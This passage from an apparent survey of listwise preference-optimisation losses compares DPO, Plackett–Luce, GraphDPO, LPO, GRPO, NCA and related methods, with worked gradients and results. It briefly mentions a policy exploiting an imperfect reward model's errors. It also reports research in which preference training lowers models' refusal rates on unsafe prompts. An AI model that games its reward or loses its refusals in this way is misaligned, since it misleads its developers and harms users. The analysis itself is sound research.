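The missing logarithm matters most for pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong. At a margin of −5, the gradient with respect to the margin has size 0.99 for DPO but 0.007c for the NDCG surrogate with τ = 1, because the surrogate's curve is flat at both ends. This prevents a mislabelled pair from dominating training, but it also means that a correctly labelled pair that the policy ranks badly wrong gets almost no correction. Like the method of Jiang and colleagues, the loss doesn't average disagreement into a finite margin.

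With a consistent ranking and scores that can move freely, the all-pairs Bradley–Terry loss approaches its minimum only as every pair gets into the right order. Zhao and colleagues argue for NDCG on the ground that the Bradley–Terry model can't guarantee an accurate ranking of a whole list. That is true when training stops early, because the average loss over pairs can be low while one pair is still in the wrong order. The methods differ in which mistakes training corrects first.

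### Multi-Preference Optimization: one set against another

Some labels only divide responses into good and bad. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, compare the two groups as wholes. If Y⁺ is the set of accepted responses, the loss is

L = −log( Σ_{i∈Y⁺} exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j) )

The fraction is the total probability that P_θ gives to the accepted set. With one accepted and one rejected response, the fraction is σ(s_w − s_l), so the loss is the DPO loss.

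When rewards are available, Gupta and colleagues accept the responses that score above the prompt's mean and reject the rest. The mean in the running example is 0.625, so A and B are accepted. The first coefficients are −0.25 each for A and B and 0.25 each for C and D. This split avoids pushing B down, but it treats a response just below the mean the same as the worst one. The two lists of labels that Plackett–Luce fails to distinguish would again give identical gradients, because the middle response is rejected in both.

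The loss can also become small without every accepted response improving. The coefficient on an accepted candidate is −P_θ,i (1 − P⁺)/P⁺, where P⁺ is the accepted set's total probability, so a candidate that is already ahead gets a larger push. If A has a score of 5 and B, C and D are still at 0, the loss is only 0.013 and the upward push on B is about 0.0001β. Training has then nearly stopped, even though B scores no higher than the bad responses C and D. This could be acceptable if one good answer is enough or if some accepted labels are wrong, but it is a poor way to teach the policy several kinds of good answer.

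A weighted version, W-MPO, adds a constant times |r_i − r̄| to each candidate's score inside the loss, where r̄ is the mean reward. With the constant set to 1, the first coefficients in the example become −0.33, −0.20, 0.14 and 0.38, so the extreme responses move most.

Gupta and colleagues prefer sets to full rankings because reliable rankings are expensive to collect, and they prefer their approach to InfoNCA because a reward model's scale may be wrong. The argument about rankings is sound when the labels are binary. The argument about scale only partly supports W-MPO, because W-MPO also depends on the size of the rewards. None of these variants has a finite optimum, since the loss keeps falling as the scores of rejected responses fall.

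### GraphDPO: ties and partial orders

Automatic checks often produce many ties. If a program marks eight answers to a mathematics problem, it might find three correct and five incorrect, with no order inside either group. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, address such cases with GraphDPO. (They are a different team from LiPO's.) The labels form a graph, with an arrow from i to j whenever i is better than j. Let W(i) be the set of responses that are worse than i. Each response with a non-empty W(i) has a loss

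ℓ_i = −s_i + log( exp(s_i) + Σ_{j∈W(i)} exp(s_j) )

and the total is the average of these. Each term is a one-hot choice of response i from a set that contains only itself and worse responses. Tied responses never appear in each other's terms, and neither do responses that the labels can't compare, such as two programs that pass different tests but the same number of them.

For two strictly ordered responses, the GraphDPO loss has a single term, which is the DPO loss. For a full ranking of K responses without ties, the sets W(i) are the shrinking sets used in Plackett–Luce, so the GraphDPO loss is just the Plackett–Luce loss divided by K − 1.

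If A and B are tied in the running example, with both better than C and C better than D, the choices are A from {A, C, D}, B from {B, C, D} and C from {C, D}. Averaging their gradients gives initial coefficients of −0.22 for both A and B, 0.06 for C and 0.39 for D. Plackett–Luce would have to put either A or B first and push them apart.

GraphDPO differs most from Multi-Preference Optimization when the labels are binary. In the earlier case, A has a score of 5 and the other three responses have 0. If C and D are treated as equally bad, GraphDPO has a separate term for B, which equals log 3 ≈ 1.10. After averaging over the two accepted responses, the push on B is still ⅓β, so GraphDPO keeps raising B's score until B is also ahead of the bad responses.

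A soft target that gives tied responses equal probabilities pulls their scores together, whereas GraphDPO leaves the difference between the scores free. GraphDPO's approach is safer when the labels give no comparison between the responses, but if people have judged them equally good, the soft target uses that information.

All of these losses give each response a single score, so the model's ranking is always transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C then A beats C. Liu, Sun and colleagues also say that splitting a ranking into pairs discards transitivity, but the losses don't differ in this respect. GraphDPO does add a treatment of ties and a shared softmax over worse responses. It also keeps hard targets, and the paper proves that driving its loss to zero requires unlimited margins. A separate KL penalty restrains the policy during training, but its weight falls to zero by the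 end.

The loss allows fractional weights on arrows for uncertain comparisons, but the experiments don't test these weights or any graph that isn't a series of levels. Many sets have few levels anyway, and a correct-or-incorrect check gives at most two. For programming problems, where each response was labelled with the share of tests it passed, eight samples from the starting model produced three or more levels on only 17.8% of prompts.

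### How many pairs a ranking is worth

A ranking of four responses contains six pairs but carries less information than six independent comparisons, because if A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C. Splitting a ranking into pairs does not account for this dependence.

The large-sample variance formulas in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, by Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, show how much precision this loses in a simple case. Suppose all K responses are equally good, each has its own reward to estimate, and rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. The table gives the number of independent comparisons between randomly chosen pairs from the same set that would be as informative as one label.

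| Label and method | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best response only | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Full ranking, split into all pairs | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce likelihood | 3.8 | 10.6 |

Splitting each ranking into pairs therefore requires about 6% more rankings for the same precision with four responses and 13% more with eight, and the disadvantage approaches a third as K grows. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, correctly say that the Plackett–Luce loss is strictly more informative than any single pair from the same list. A closer comparison is with the loss over all pairs, which captures most of the same information.

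The value of the best-only label is 2(K − 1)/K comparisons, which stays below 2 however long the list is. Work on bandits, where an algorithm chooses what to compare next, finds a similar limit. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that when an algorithm sees only the winner of each set, the number of rounds needed to find a near-best item grows at the same rate as with pairs, whatever the size of the set. Ranked feedback on the top few items reduces that number. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds the same limit on winner-only feedback when the goal is to rank all the items. It is therefore worth asking people who read eight responses for more than their favourite.

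These results assume that the Plackett–Luce model is true, and *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) warns that part of the benefit may come from that assumption. The paper shows that ranking K items at once can cut the number of queries by a factor proportional to K. The proof puts about K/2 copies of the same two items into one list to get K/2 independent comparisons, but a real person would be unlikely to judge each copy independently. Human attention also limits how many items a person can compare at once, and Zhu, Jiao and Jordan cite advice to ask for preferences among no more than seven options.

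A later result partly resolves a weakness in their theory, whose error bound got worse as rankings got longer. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), Lee, Yi and Oh prove that longer rankings can improve sample efficiency under Plackett–Luce if the learner chooses informative sets to rank. But they also found that splitting the same rankings into pairs took less computation and performed better in experiments. The same paper describes Xu and Kankanhalli's finding that small changes in a nearly certain preference can greatly alter the predicted outcomes of other comparisons. This happens under both Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce, though Plackett–Luce is less sensitive.

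Even an accurate reward estimate doesn't ensure a good policy. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan construct a problem with four actions where always taking the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. Some actions appear in too few of the comparisons, so one of them can look best by chance. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from the estimates solves this, and it is still needed when rankings replace pairs. They interpret the regularisation in InstructGPT as having a similar effect.

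### Computing cost

Every loss in this section starts from the same K scores, so the main computation is the same. The policy and the reference policy each process K responses, and the rest is arithmetic on K numbers. With eight candidates, the all-pairs loss has 28 terms but needs only eight log-probabilities from each model. A program that treated the 28 pairs as separate DPO examples would run 56 responses through each model, processing each candidate seven times. Gupta and colleagues object to the amount of compute all-pairs DPO needs, but their objection applies to this wasteful version.

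Memory grows with K for the same reason. Training has to store intermediate values for each response until it computes the gradient, but all pairs that include a response share the same stored values. If responses have similar lengths, a set of eight takes about four times as much memory as a pair. The full K × K table of margins adds only 64 numbers for K = 8.

If eight long responses don't fit in memory together, a developer can backpropagate through them one at a time, because the gradient is a sum of one coefficient per candidate times ∇ log π_θ(y_i|x). A first pass computes the K log-probabilities, which determine the coefficients, without storing the intermediate values. A second pass then computes and adds up the weighted gradients. Memory use no longer depends on K, but each response needs an extra forward pass, which adds about a third more computation if a backward pass takes twice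 as much as a forward pass.

Differences in the losses' arithmetic hardly matter at these set sizes. Liu, Sun and colleagues give an algorithm for GraphDPO whose running time grows in proportion to K when the labels form levels. Their experiments used a simpler loop that grows with K², and they describe its computation as negligible beside the network passes for up to nine responses. Sampling and labelling take more resources, especially with LiPO's pairwise labels.

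### Matching the loss to the labels

The choice of loss depends more on the available labels than on theory. If some responses are tied, using a loss that requires a strict order means ranking them arbitrarily. A loss that uses only the order ignores the size of the score differences, which is useful information when the scores are reliable.

| Available label | Suitable loss | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
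| Separate judgements on some pairs | Logistic loss on those pairs | Hard labels have no finite optimum |
| Best response only | Softmax cross-entropy with a one-hot target | Pushes down good runners-up |
| Full ranking by people, few ties | Plackett–Luce, or logistic loss over all pairs | Ignores the size of the gaps |
| Accepted and rejected, one good answer is enough | Multi-Preference Optimization | Can neglect some accepted responses |
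| Accepted and rejected, all accepted answers should gain | GraphDPO with two levels | Targets are still one-hot |
| Several levels with ties or incomparable responses | GraphDPO | No evidence yet on graphs without levels |
| Scores with a rough but useful sense of distance | LiPO-λ | Scores set the weights, not the final margins |
| Scores with some badly wrong labels | NDCG surrogate | Weak correction of large ranking errors |
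| Rewards whose differences match preference strength | Softmax cross-entropy with a soft target | Needs a well-chosen α |

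## Using target distributions in reinforcement learning on fresh samples

The methods so far mostly train on candidates collected before training starts, whereas reinforcement learning on fresh samples generates new candidates throughout training. In each iteration, the current policy generates a group of K responses to every prompt in a batch, a checking program or reward model scores them, and one or more gradient updates produce the policy for the next iteration. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when a program can check whether an answer is correct, as it can for many mathematics and coding problems.

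The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, A_k = (R_k − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The first update weights the gradient of response k's log-probability by A_k/K, so responses with above-average rewards become more likely. On later updates, GRPO multiplies each token's weight by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time. Clipping removes a token's contribution to the gradient once that ratio has moved about 20% in the direction the advantage favours. Some versions also add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

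A scored group is a candidate set, so a developer could instead fit a target distribution to it, as Qu and colleagues do in their reinforcement-learning method, Listwise Policy Optimization (LPO).

### How LPO works

LPO first needs a distribution over the group. It measures change relative to the behaviour policy π_b, the copy of the model that wrote the responses:

s_k = log( π_θ(y_k|x)/π_b(y_k|x) ), P_θ = softmax(s)

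This is the usual score with β = 1 and π_b in place of π_ref, except that LPO averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response instead of summing them.

The second step sets the target. Let P_t and s_t be the values of P_θ and s just before the update. The target is the distribution w over the K responses that maximises

Σ_k w_k R_k − τ KL(w‖P_t)

This is the KL-regularised objective from the derivation of DPO, restricted to the group, and the same algebra solves it:

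w* = softmax(R/τ + s_t)

The constant τ is the target temperature, written α in earlier sections. LPO's published algorithm always updates the policy that has just generated the responses, so s_t = 0 and the target is softmax(R/τ). The s_t term would matter if training reused responses from earlier iterations.

The last step, which Qu and colleagues call projection, moves P_θ towards w* by minimising a divergence. For the forward KL, KL(w*‖P_θ), the derivative with respect to s_k is P_θ,k − w*_k, as for any softmax cross-entropy. For the reverse KL, KL(P_θ‖w*), it is

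P_θ,k ( log(P_θ,k/w*_k) − KL(P_θ‖w*) )

As with the forward KL, these derivatives sum to zero over the group and vanish when P_θ equals the target.

Qu and colleagues prove that reaching the target always raises the expected reward unless P_t already equals the target. This expected reward is the average over the K sampled responses, weighted by P_θ, so the guarantee doesn't cover responses the policy generates later.

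### A policy gradient as a step towards a target

Qu and colleagues also show that GRPO's first update is already a step of this kind. Take softmax(A) as the target, where A is the list of advantages. At the sampling policy all scores are 0 and P_θ,k = 1/K. Since log w*_k equals A_k minus a constant,

log(P_θ,k/w*_k) = C − A_k

with the same C for every response. The reverse KL is the average of these K numbers, which is C, because the advantages average to zero. Putting both into the derivative above gives

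(1/K)(C − A_k − C) = −A_k/K

Gradient descent on the reverse KL therefore pushes response k by A_k/K, exactly as GRPO does.

Subtracting μ from every reward doesn't change the softmax, so softmax(A) equals softmax(R/σ), and GRPO's implicit temperature is σ. Dr.GRPO, a variant that omits the division by σ, has a temperature of 1. Another variant, MaxRL, divides by μ instead, so its temperature is μ.

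The equality holds only at the sampling policy. After an update, P_θ is no longer uniform, and the reverse KL gains a term of about −(s_k − s̄)/K, where s̄ is the mean score. This term moves the scores back toward their mean, and GRPO has no similar term. For small changes, the two coefficients differ by at most an amount proportional to the largest |π_θ/π_b − 1| in the group. Clipping and any KL penalty to a reference policy make the two methods differ further.

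The gradient at one point also doesn't determine a unique target. For any positive constant c, the loss c KL(P_θ‖softmax(A/c)) has the same gradient at the sampling policy, because the factor outside cancels the one inside. GRPO's first update is therefore equally consistent with a flat target and a large step, or a sharp target and a small step. Calling softmax(R/σ) GRPO's target means choosing c = 1. The target becomes a property of the algorithm only when the loss keeps it fixed over further updates, as LPO's does.

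### Eight responses, two of them correct

If a checker gives a reward of 1 to two of eight responses and 0 to the other six, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. With τ = 0.433, a correct response gets exp(1/0.433) ≈ 10.1 times the target probability of a wrong one. Each correct response has a target probability of 10.1/(2 × 10.1 + 6) ≈ 0.385, and each wrong one has about 0.038.

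Each of the eight responses starts with probability 0.125 under P_θ. On the first update, forward KL pushes each correct response up by 0.260 and each wrong one down by 0.087. GRPO's advantages are 1.73 for correct responses and −0.58 for wrong ones. Dividing these by eight gives pushes of 0.217 up and 0.072 down, the same as reverse KL.

The forward pushes are all 1.2 times the GRPO pushes. In any group with only two reward values, each method gives every correct response the same push and every wrong response the same push, and its pushes sum to zero. The two methods therefore push in the same direction on a given prompt and differ only in the size of their pushes. The table shows how the relative size depends on the number of correct responses, with τ = σ throughout.

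| Correct out of 8 | Target for each correct response | Total upward push, GRPO or reverse KL | Total upward push, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.746 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.385 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.220 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.161 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.142 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

GRPO updates the policy equally strongly on a prompt that the policy solves in one of eight attempts and on one that it solves in seven. Forward KL's update is about five times as strong on the first prompt as on the second, so it concentrates training on difficult prompts.

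If all eight responses to a prompt get the same reward, that prompt contributes no gradient to the first update, so a group of eight wrong answers doesn't lower the probability of any of them.

### LPO with two responses, and DPO

With K = 2 and rewards of 1 and 0, the forward-KL loss is the soft pairwise loss with a target of σ(1/τ) on the correct response. As τ approaches 0, the loss approaches the DPO loss with β = 1. GRPO's temperature for such a pair is 0.5, which gives a target of σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

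The policies that the two methods compare with also differ. DPO measures every change from the same frozen π_ref, while LPO starts afresh from the current policy in each iteration. Its soft targets therefore compound. Qu and colleagues show that if each iteration could apply the target exactly to all possible responses, the policy after t iterations would be

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp( tR(x, y)/τ )

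This has the same form as the optimal policy behind DPO, but with a temperature of τ/t, which falls with each iteration. If each iteration multiplies the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one by 10, three iterations multiply it by 1,000. A soft target therefore limits the margins between answers only when the reference is fixed. Growing margins are mostly desirable with a reliable checker, since wrong answers should disappear. With an imperfect reward model, they can lead the policy to exploit the model's errors, unless the developer adds a penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy. LPO's experiments had no such penalty.

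In the ideal formula, the probabilities of all correct answers increase by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. Actual training uses only a few samples, so it raises the probability of a rarely sampled correct approach less often than that of a common one.

### Results for LPO

Qu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics, programming, geometry with diagrams, and Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The main runs used Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and eight responses per prompt. They compared each of three baselines, GRPO, Dr.GRPO and MaxRL, with forward-KL and reverse-KL versions of LPO at the baseline's own temperature τ, so a better choice of τ can't explain the differences. They did this for five combinations of model and task, giving 15 settings.

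Pass@1 is the average share of correct responses, and Pass@k is the share of prompts for which at least one of k responses is correct. The table counts the settings in which each version's training curve was above its baseline's.

| Version of LPO | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Reverse KL | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

On Pass@k, the forward version also beat the reverse version in 13 settings.

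The paper's final scores on six mathematics benchmarks are more mixed than these counts suggest. For the 8-billion-parameter model, forward KL raised GRPO's average Pass@1 from 47.6 to 50.3 and its Pass@k from 54.5 to 58.3. But it raised Dr.GRPO's Pass@1 by only 0.4 points and lowered its Pass@k from 60.4 to 59.4, and reverse KL was worse than Dr.GRPO on both. In a larger run with a 14-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 problems, forward KL took 70 steps to match the peak that GRPO reached at 200. Reverse KL did about as well as GRPO on Pass@1 in that run, and better on Pass@k.

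The reverse version's success is harder to explain than the forward version's. Each batch provided two updates, on separate halves of its prompts. Reverse KL and GRPO have the same gradient on the first update, and the policy has moved only one small step by the second. When Qu and colleagues made a single update per batch on Countdown, the two methods' curves were practically indistinguishable, as the theory predicts. The gains in the main runs therefore depend on the second update. The small policy change before that update may matter more than the approximation suggests, but the two methods also clip differently, and some of the gains could be ordinary variation between runs.

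The group-size test used training runs on Countdown with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses per prompt. Both versions of LPO stayed competitive with GRPO at every size, and their advantage was clearest in small groups. Changing the group size K also changes the target. With τ = σ and one correct response, the score gap between correct and wrong responses in the target is K/√(K − 1), which rises from 2 for K = 2 to 5.7 for K = 32.

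Another test kept LPO's target but removed the shared normalisation, training with the simple imitation loss from earlier, −Σ_k w*_k log π_θ(y_k|x). Performance on mathematics dropped severely. Under this loss, a group of eight wrong answers no longer has zero gradient, since training imitates each of them with a weight of 1/8. On the first update, the upward pushes on wrong answers should nearly average out over many groups, because a model that imitates its own random samples doesn't change on average. (With summed log-probabilities, the cancellation would be exact.) But the pushes add a lot of noise to each update, most of which LPO removes by subtracting 1/K from every weight.

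### Forward KL, reverse KL and the diversity of responses

Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when P_θ equals the target, so they lead to different policies only if the policy can't match the target or training stops early. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) examines the first case. Under forward KL, a policy that can't match the target spreads its probability over all the target's peaks and may also give high probability to poor responses between them. Under reverse KL, it concentrates on the main peaks. The paper proposes a reverse-KL method, EXO, because maximising the KL-regularised reward is the same as minimising a reverse KL.

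In the example with two correct responses, suppose P_θ is 0.76 for the first and 0.01 for the second, with the wrong responses at their targets. The forward KL is then 1.14 and the reverse KL is 0.48. If the second response's probability fell to 0, the forward KL would be infinite, but the reverse KL would be only 0.53. At a probability of 0.01, forward KL pushes the second response up with a gradient of 0.375, and reverse KL with a gradient of only 0.041. The reverse KL gradient is smaller because it includes the factor P_θ,k.

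Qu and colleagues attribute the forward version's better Pass@k to the fact that it preserves several correct approaches. They prove a lower bound on P_θ for responses with substantial target probability, but the bound is loose. In the example, even when P_θ matches the target exactly, the bound for each correct response is only 0.142, while the true value is 0.385.

This explanation requires P_θ to move well away from uniform, which it could hardly do in these experiments. LPO also clips token ratios at 0.8 and 1.2. If every token of the two correct responses reached the upper limit and every token of the wrong ones reached the lower limit, P_θ would be 0.167 for each correct response, compared with 0.125 under a uniform distribution and a target of 0.385. After one or two small updates, the change is much smaller. When P_θ is this close to uniform, neither divergence favours one correct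 response over another.

The table of total pushes suggests a simpler reason. Forward KL pushes harder on prompts that the policy rarely solves, and Pass@k improves most when a prompt goes from no correct answers to at least one. Giving GRPO's prompts the weights in the forward-KL column would test this. If Pass@k then improved as much as it does with forward KL, the direction of the KL would matter only because it changes those weights.

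Forward KL showed little loss in average accuracy, since both the forward and reverse versions beat their baselines on Pass@1 in 13 settings. In the group-size test, though, the reverse version scored higher on Pass@1 and the forward version on Pass@64.

### Target Policy Optimization

A month before LPO, Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, published a very similar method. It standardises the rewards in a group to get u_i, which are the same as GRPO's advantages, and multiplies the old probabilities by exp(u_i) to get the target:

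q_i ∝ π_old(y_i|x) exp(u_i)

Target Policy Optimization then fits q by cross-entropy, using a softmax of the policy's raw log-probabilities instead of the log-ratios LPO uses. The optimum is the same as for LPO's forward version at τ = σ, where each log-ratio equals u_i plus a constant. The gradients before the optimum differ because it starts from the responses' own probabilities, while LPO starts from a uniform distribution.

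This could be a serious weakness for long responses. Kaddour defines a response's log-probability as the sum over its tokens, and these sums can easily differ by 20 between two responses of several hundred tokens. If a wrong response is ahead by that much, its old probability within the pair is almost 1. In a group of 16, the factor exp(u_i) can multiply a correct response's odds by at most about 62, so the target also stays almost entirely on the wrong response. The push on the correct one is then around one ten-millionth. The method still trained language models successfully, so the problem may be milder in practice than this calculation implies.

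Most of the experiments use small models on artificial tasks, such as reversing a short sequence of symbols. With sequences of ten symbols and a reward only for a perfect answer, the method's final error rate was 7.4%, compared with 50.4% for GRPO. Leaving the old probabilities out of the target raised the error above 99%. LPO's target also lacks them, but LPO includes them in its scores, so this result doesn't count against it.

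Kaddour also analyses a toy problem with ten actions, one of them correct. GRPO, Target Policy Optimization and supervised training on the correct action all push in the same direction, but weight each prompt differently. Relative to a weight of 1 for supervised training, Target Policy Optimization has a weight of 0.73 and GRPO 0.33 at a 10% success rate. The same formulas give 0.96 and 3 at a 90% success rate. Compared with GRPO, Target Policy Optimization therefore shifts weight towards difficult prompts, as forward KL does in LPO.

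A fixed target helps more when training reuses each batch. On sequences of eight symbols, Target Policy Optimization's final error stayed below 2.3% with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 passes over each batch. GRPO's error rose from 4.3% with one pass to 37.6% with two, then fell to 1.1% with 16. Groups whose responses all received the same reward were also useful. They made up about 90% of groups at the start, and removing them from GRPO's training raised its error from 6.3% to 29.7%. Kaddour suggests that on later passes these groups keep the policy close to the one that generated the batch.

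The language-model tests used two models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and 16 responses per prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Target Policy Optimization and GRPO both ended at about 85% to 87%, but Target Policy Optimization improved faster at first. On a graph-colouring task, Qwen3-1.7B reached a training score of about 0.96 with Target Policy Optimization and stayed near zero for 300 steps with GRPO. Kaddour lists the scale of the tests as a limitation, along with the standardisation, which inflates tiny differences in reward.

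LPO and Target Policy Optimization have very similar losses, so the results for each give some support to the other, but neither set of experiments includes the other method. Neither method seems to have been independently replicated yet.

### Weighted imitation from a fixed reference policy

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, fit a similar target without repeated sampling. Their method, BOLT, draws N responses per prompt from a fixed reference policy, scores them, and gives each the weight exp(r/τ)/Ẑ, where Ẑ is the average of exp(r/τ) over the N responses. Ordinary supervised training then maximises the weighted log-probability of the stored responses. This kind of loss failed in LPO's test, but BOLT uses it for a different purpose, to train the policy over several passes through one fixed dataset.

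They prove that with unlimited samples from π_ref, these weights lead to π_ref exp(r/τ)/Z, the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective. They also prove that no other weights do this, apart from multiplying all the weights for a prompt by the same constant. If the samples come from another policy q, the same weights lead to a distribution proportional to q exp(r/τ), and correcting this requires multiplying the weights by π_ref/q. A listwise loss with scores relative to π_ref doesn't need this correction.

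The main limitation is that good responses may be missing from the samples. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, eight samples will all be wrong 92% of the time, and 100 samples will all be wrong 37% of the time. When every answer in a group is wrong, each gets a weight of 1, so training imitates them, and further passes can't supply the missing solution. Shu and colleagues calculate that if the stored responses cover a share c of the optimal policy's probability, any policy confined to them falls short of the best regularised reward by at least τ log(1/c). Sampling again from the improved policy can supply the missing responses, but this brings back the cycle of reinforcement learning. Shu and colleagues' experiments are single runs on Qwen models.

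BOLT fits the policy to its target by minimising forward KL, but the shortfall in regularised reward is τ times the reverse KL. A policy can therefore have a small training error and still lose a lot of regularised reward by giving probability to responses that the target almost rules out. Shu and colleagues give conditions under which a small forward KL ensures a small reverse KL, but these become harder to meet as τ falls. *GIST* (2026), which is about selecting data for this kind of offline training, points out the same mismatch.

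*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) lists other methods that fit the same target, including AWR and REBEL. AWR uses weighted likelihood, as BOLT does, while REBEL uses squared error to match differences in log-ratio to differences in reward. REBEL is close to an online form of the reward regression described earlier as a remedy for one-hot labels.

Some methods use only the order of the responses. *Follow the Winners* (2026) derives an update from the Plackett–Luce likelihood of a ranked batch, with a KL term that keeps the policy near a reference. When several checkers score different qualities, *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) trains on a partial order instead of combining the scores into one reward. Two responses can therefore stay unranked relative to each other when each is better on a different check.

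## How training goes wrong and how to detect it

A falling training loss means the policy's scores fit the labels better, but the policy's answers may not be improving. The loss curve looks normal in several common failures.

### Every candidate becomes less likely

In many DPO runs, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fall, but the rejected response's falls faster. The margin therefore widens and the loss drops as intended, but the policy becomes less likely to write the response that people preferred. Chen and colleagues saw the same decline with InfoNCA.

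The loss depends only on differences between scores, so every candidate can become less likely without changing the loss. For example, with β = 0.1, lowering every score by 5 makes each candidate exp(50) times less likely.

Some decline is consistent with the theory. At the ideal optimum, the log-ratio of a response is r/(αβ) − log Z(x). If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, log Z(x) is 1/(2(αβ)²), so a response becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds 1/(2αβ). With αβ = 0.1 the threshold is 5, while the best of four samples has an average reward of about 1. The ideal policy would assign less probability to all four and more to better responses that are much rarer. The decline is harmful when the lost probability goes to worse responses instead.

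Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this decline "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that it can be harmful even in a tiny problem. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with two one-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained notably were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

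The cause lies in how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own. The dot product of the two is the token's logit, and a softmax of the logits gives the probabilities. Suppose one component of the token vectors is +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and the policy currently gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Training can widen the margin of "No" over "Never" by raising the matching component of the hidden embedding. Raising it by 1 changes the three logits by +1, −1 and −2, and the probabilities become 0.47, 0.51 and 0.02. Another step of the same size makes "Yes" the most likely token, at 0.87. The margin has grown at each step, as the loss requires. (Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps the preferred token.)

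For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the hidden embeddings. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. When models were trained on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, ranking the subsets by score gave the same order as ranking them by the size of the fall. Training on low-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall.

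Preference training can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often, even when the training data favours refusals. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated two responses to each unsafe prompt. Refusals were preferred to other answers, and a reward model broke ties. After training on these pairs, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so most of the training raised the probability of one refusal and lowered that of a very similar one.

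These experiments cover only pairs, but a hard-labelled candidate set has the same problem when several candidates are alike. The pushes in a listwise loss sum to zero, so they are always a combination of pairwise contrasts. A soft target could avoid the worst of these contrasts. If every refusal had the same reward, a set of four refusals would produce no gradient at the start of training, and in a mixed set all the refusals would go up together.

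Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the log-probability of the chosen response also prevented the fall, although filtering raised the refusal rate more. Filtering had to discard at least 85% of the pairs to work, however, so the supervised term may be more practical when the dataset is small.

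### NCA: fitting the level of the scores

NCA, the companion loss to InfoNCA, addresses the missing constraint directly. Its derivation starts from a single response, drawn with equal probability from the optimal policy or the reference policy, and asks which of the two it came from. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the optimal policy is σ(r/α − log Z(x)). There is no second response to cancel Z(x), so a policy that answers correctly must get the level of its scores right as well as their differences. With Z(x) estimated from the K candidates, the loss is

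L_NCA = −Σ_i ( p*_i log σ(s_i) + (1/K) log σ(−s_i) )

The first term raises each score in proportion to the candidate's target probability, and the second lowers every score with equal weight. The loss is lowest when each s_i = log(K p*_i). In the running example, where A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 1.5, 0 and −1, these scores are 0.80, 0.30, −1.20 and −2.20 at α = 1. The differences between them are the same as under the listwise loss, but adding a constant to all four now raises the loss. If all four scores had fallen to −1, NCA would push A and B up by 0.34 and 0.18, in multiples of β, and C and D down by only 0.01 and 0.05, whereas the listwise pushes would still sum to zero.

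For a pair with a one-hot label, NCA's loss is lowest when the winner's score is log 2, or about 0.69. At β = 0.1, this score makes the winner about 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. The loser's score still has no lower limit, so NCA only partly removes the drift described earlier for one-hot targets.

The derivation also assumes β = 1. The average of π_θ/π_ref over the reference policy's responses is always 1, and with a smaller β, no policy can meet this constraint and reach NCA's target scores on all of those responses. NCA then still pushes up the likelihood of good candidates, but there is no exact guarantee about the optimum.

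Chen and colleagues tested NCA against DPO on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired solutions to reasoning problems. The table gives the average over eight benchmarks, five in mathematics and two in programming.

| Model | Before | After DPO | After NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
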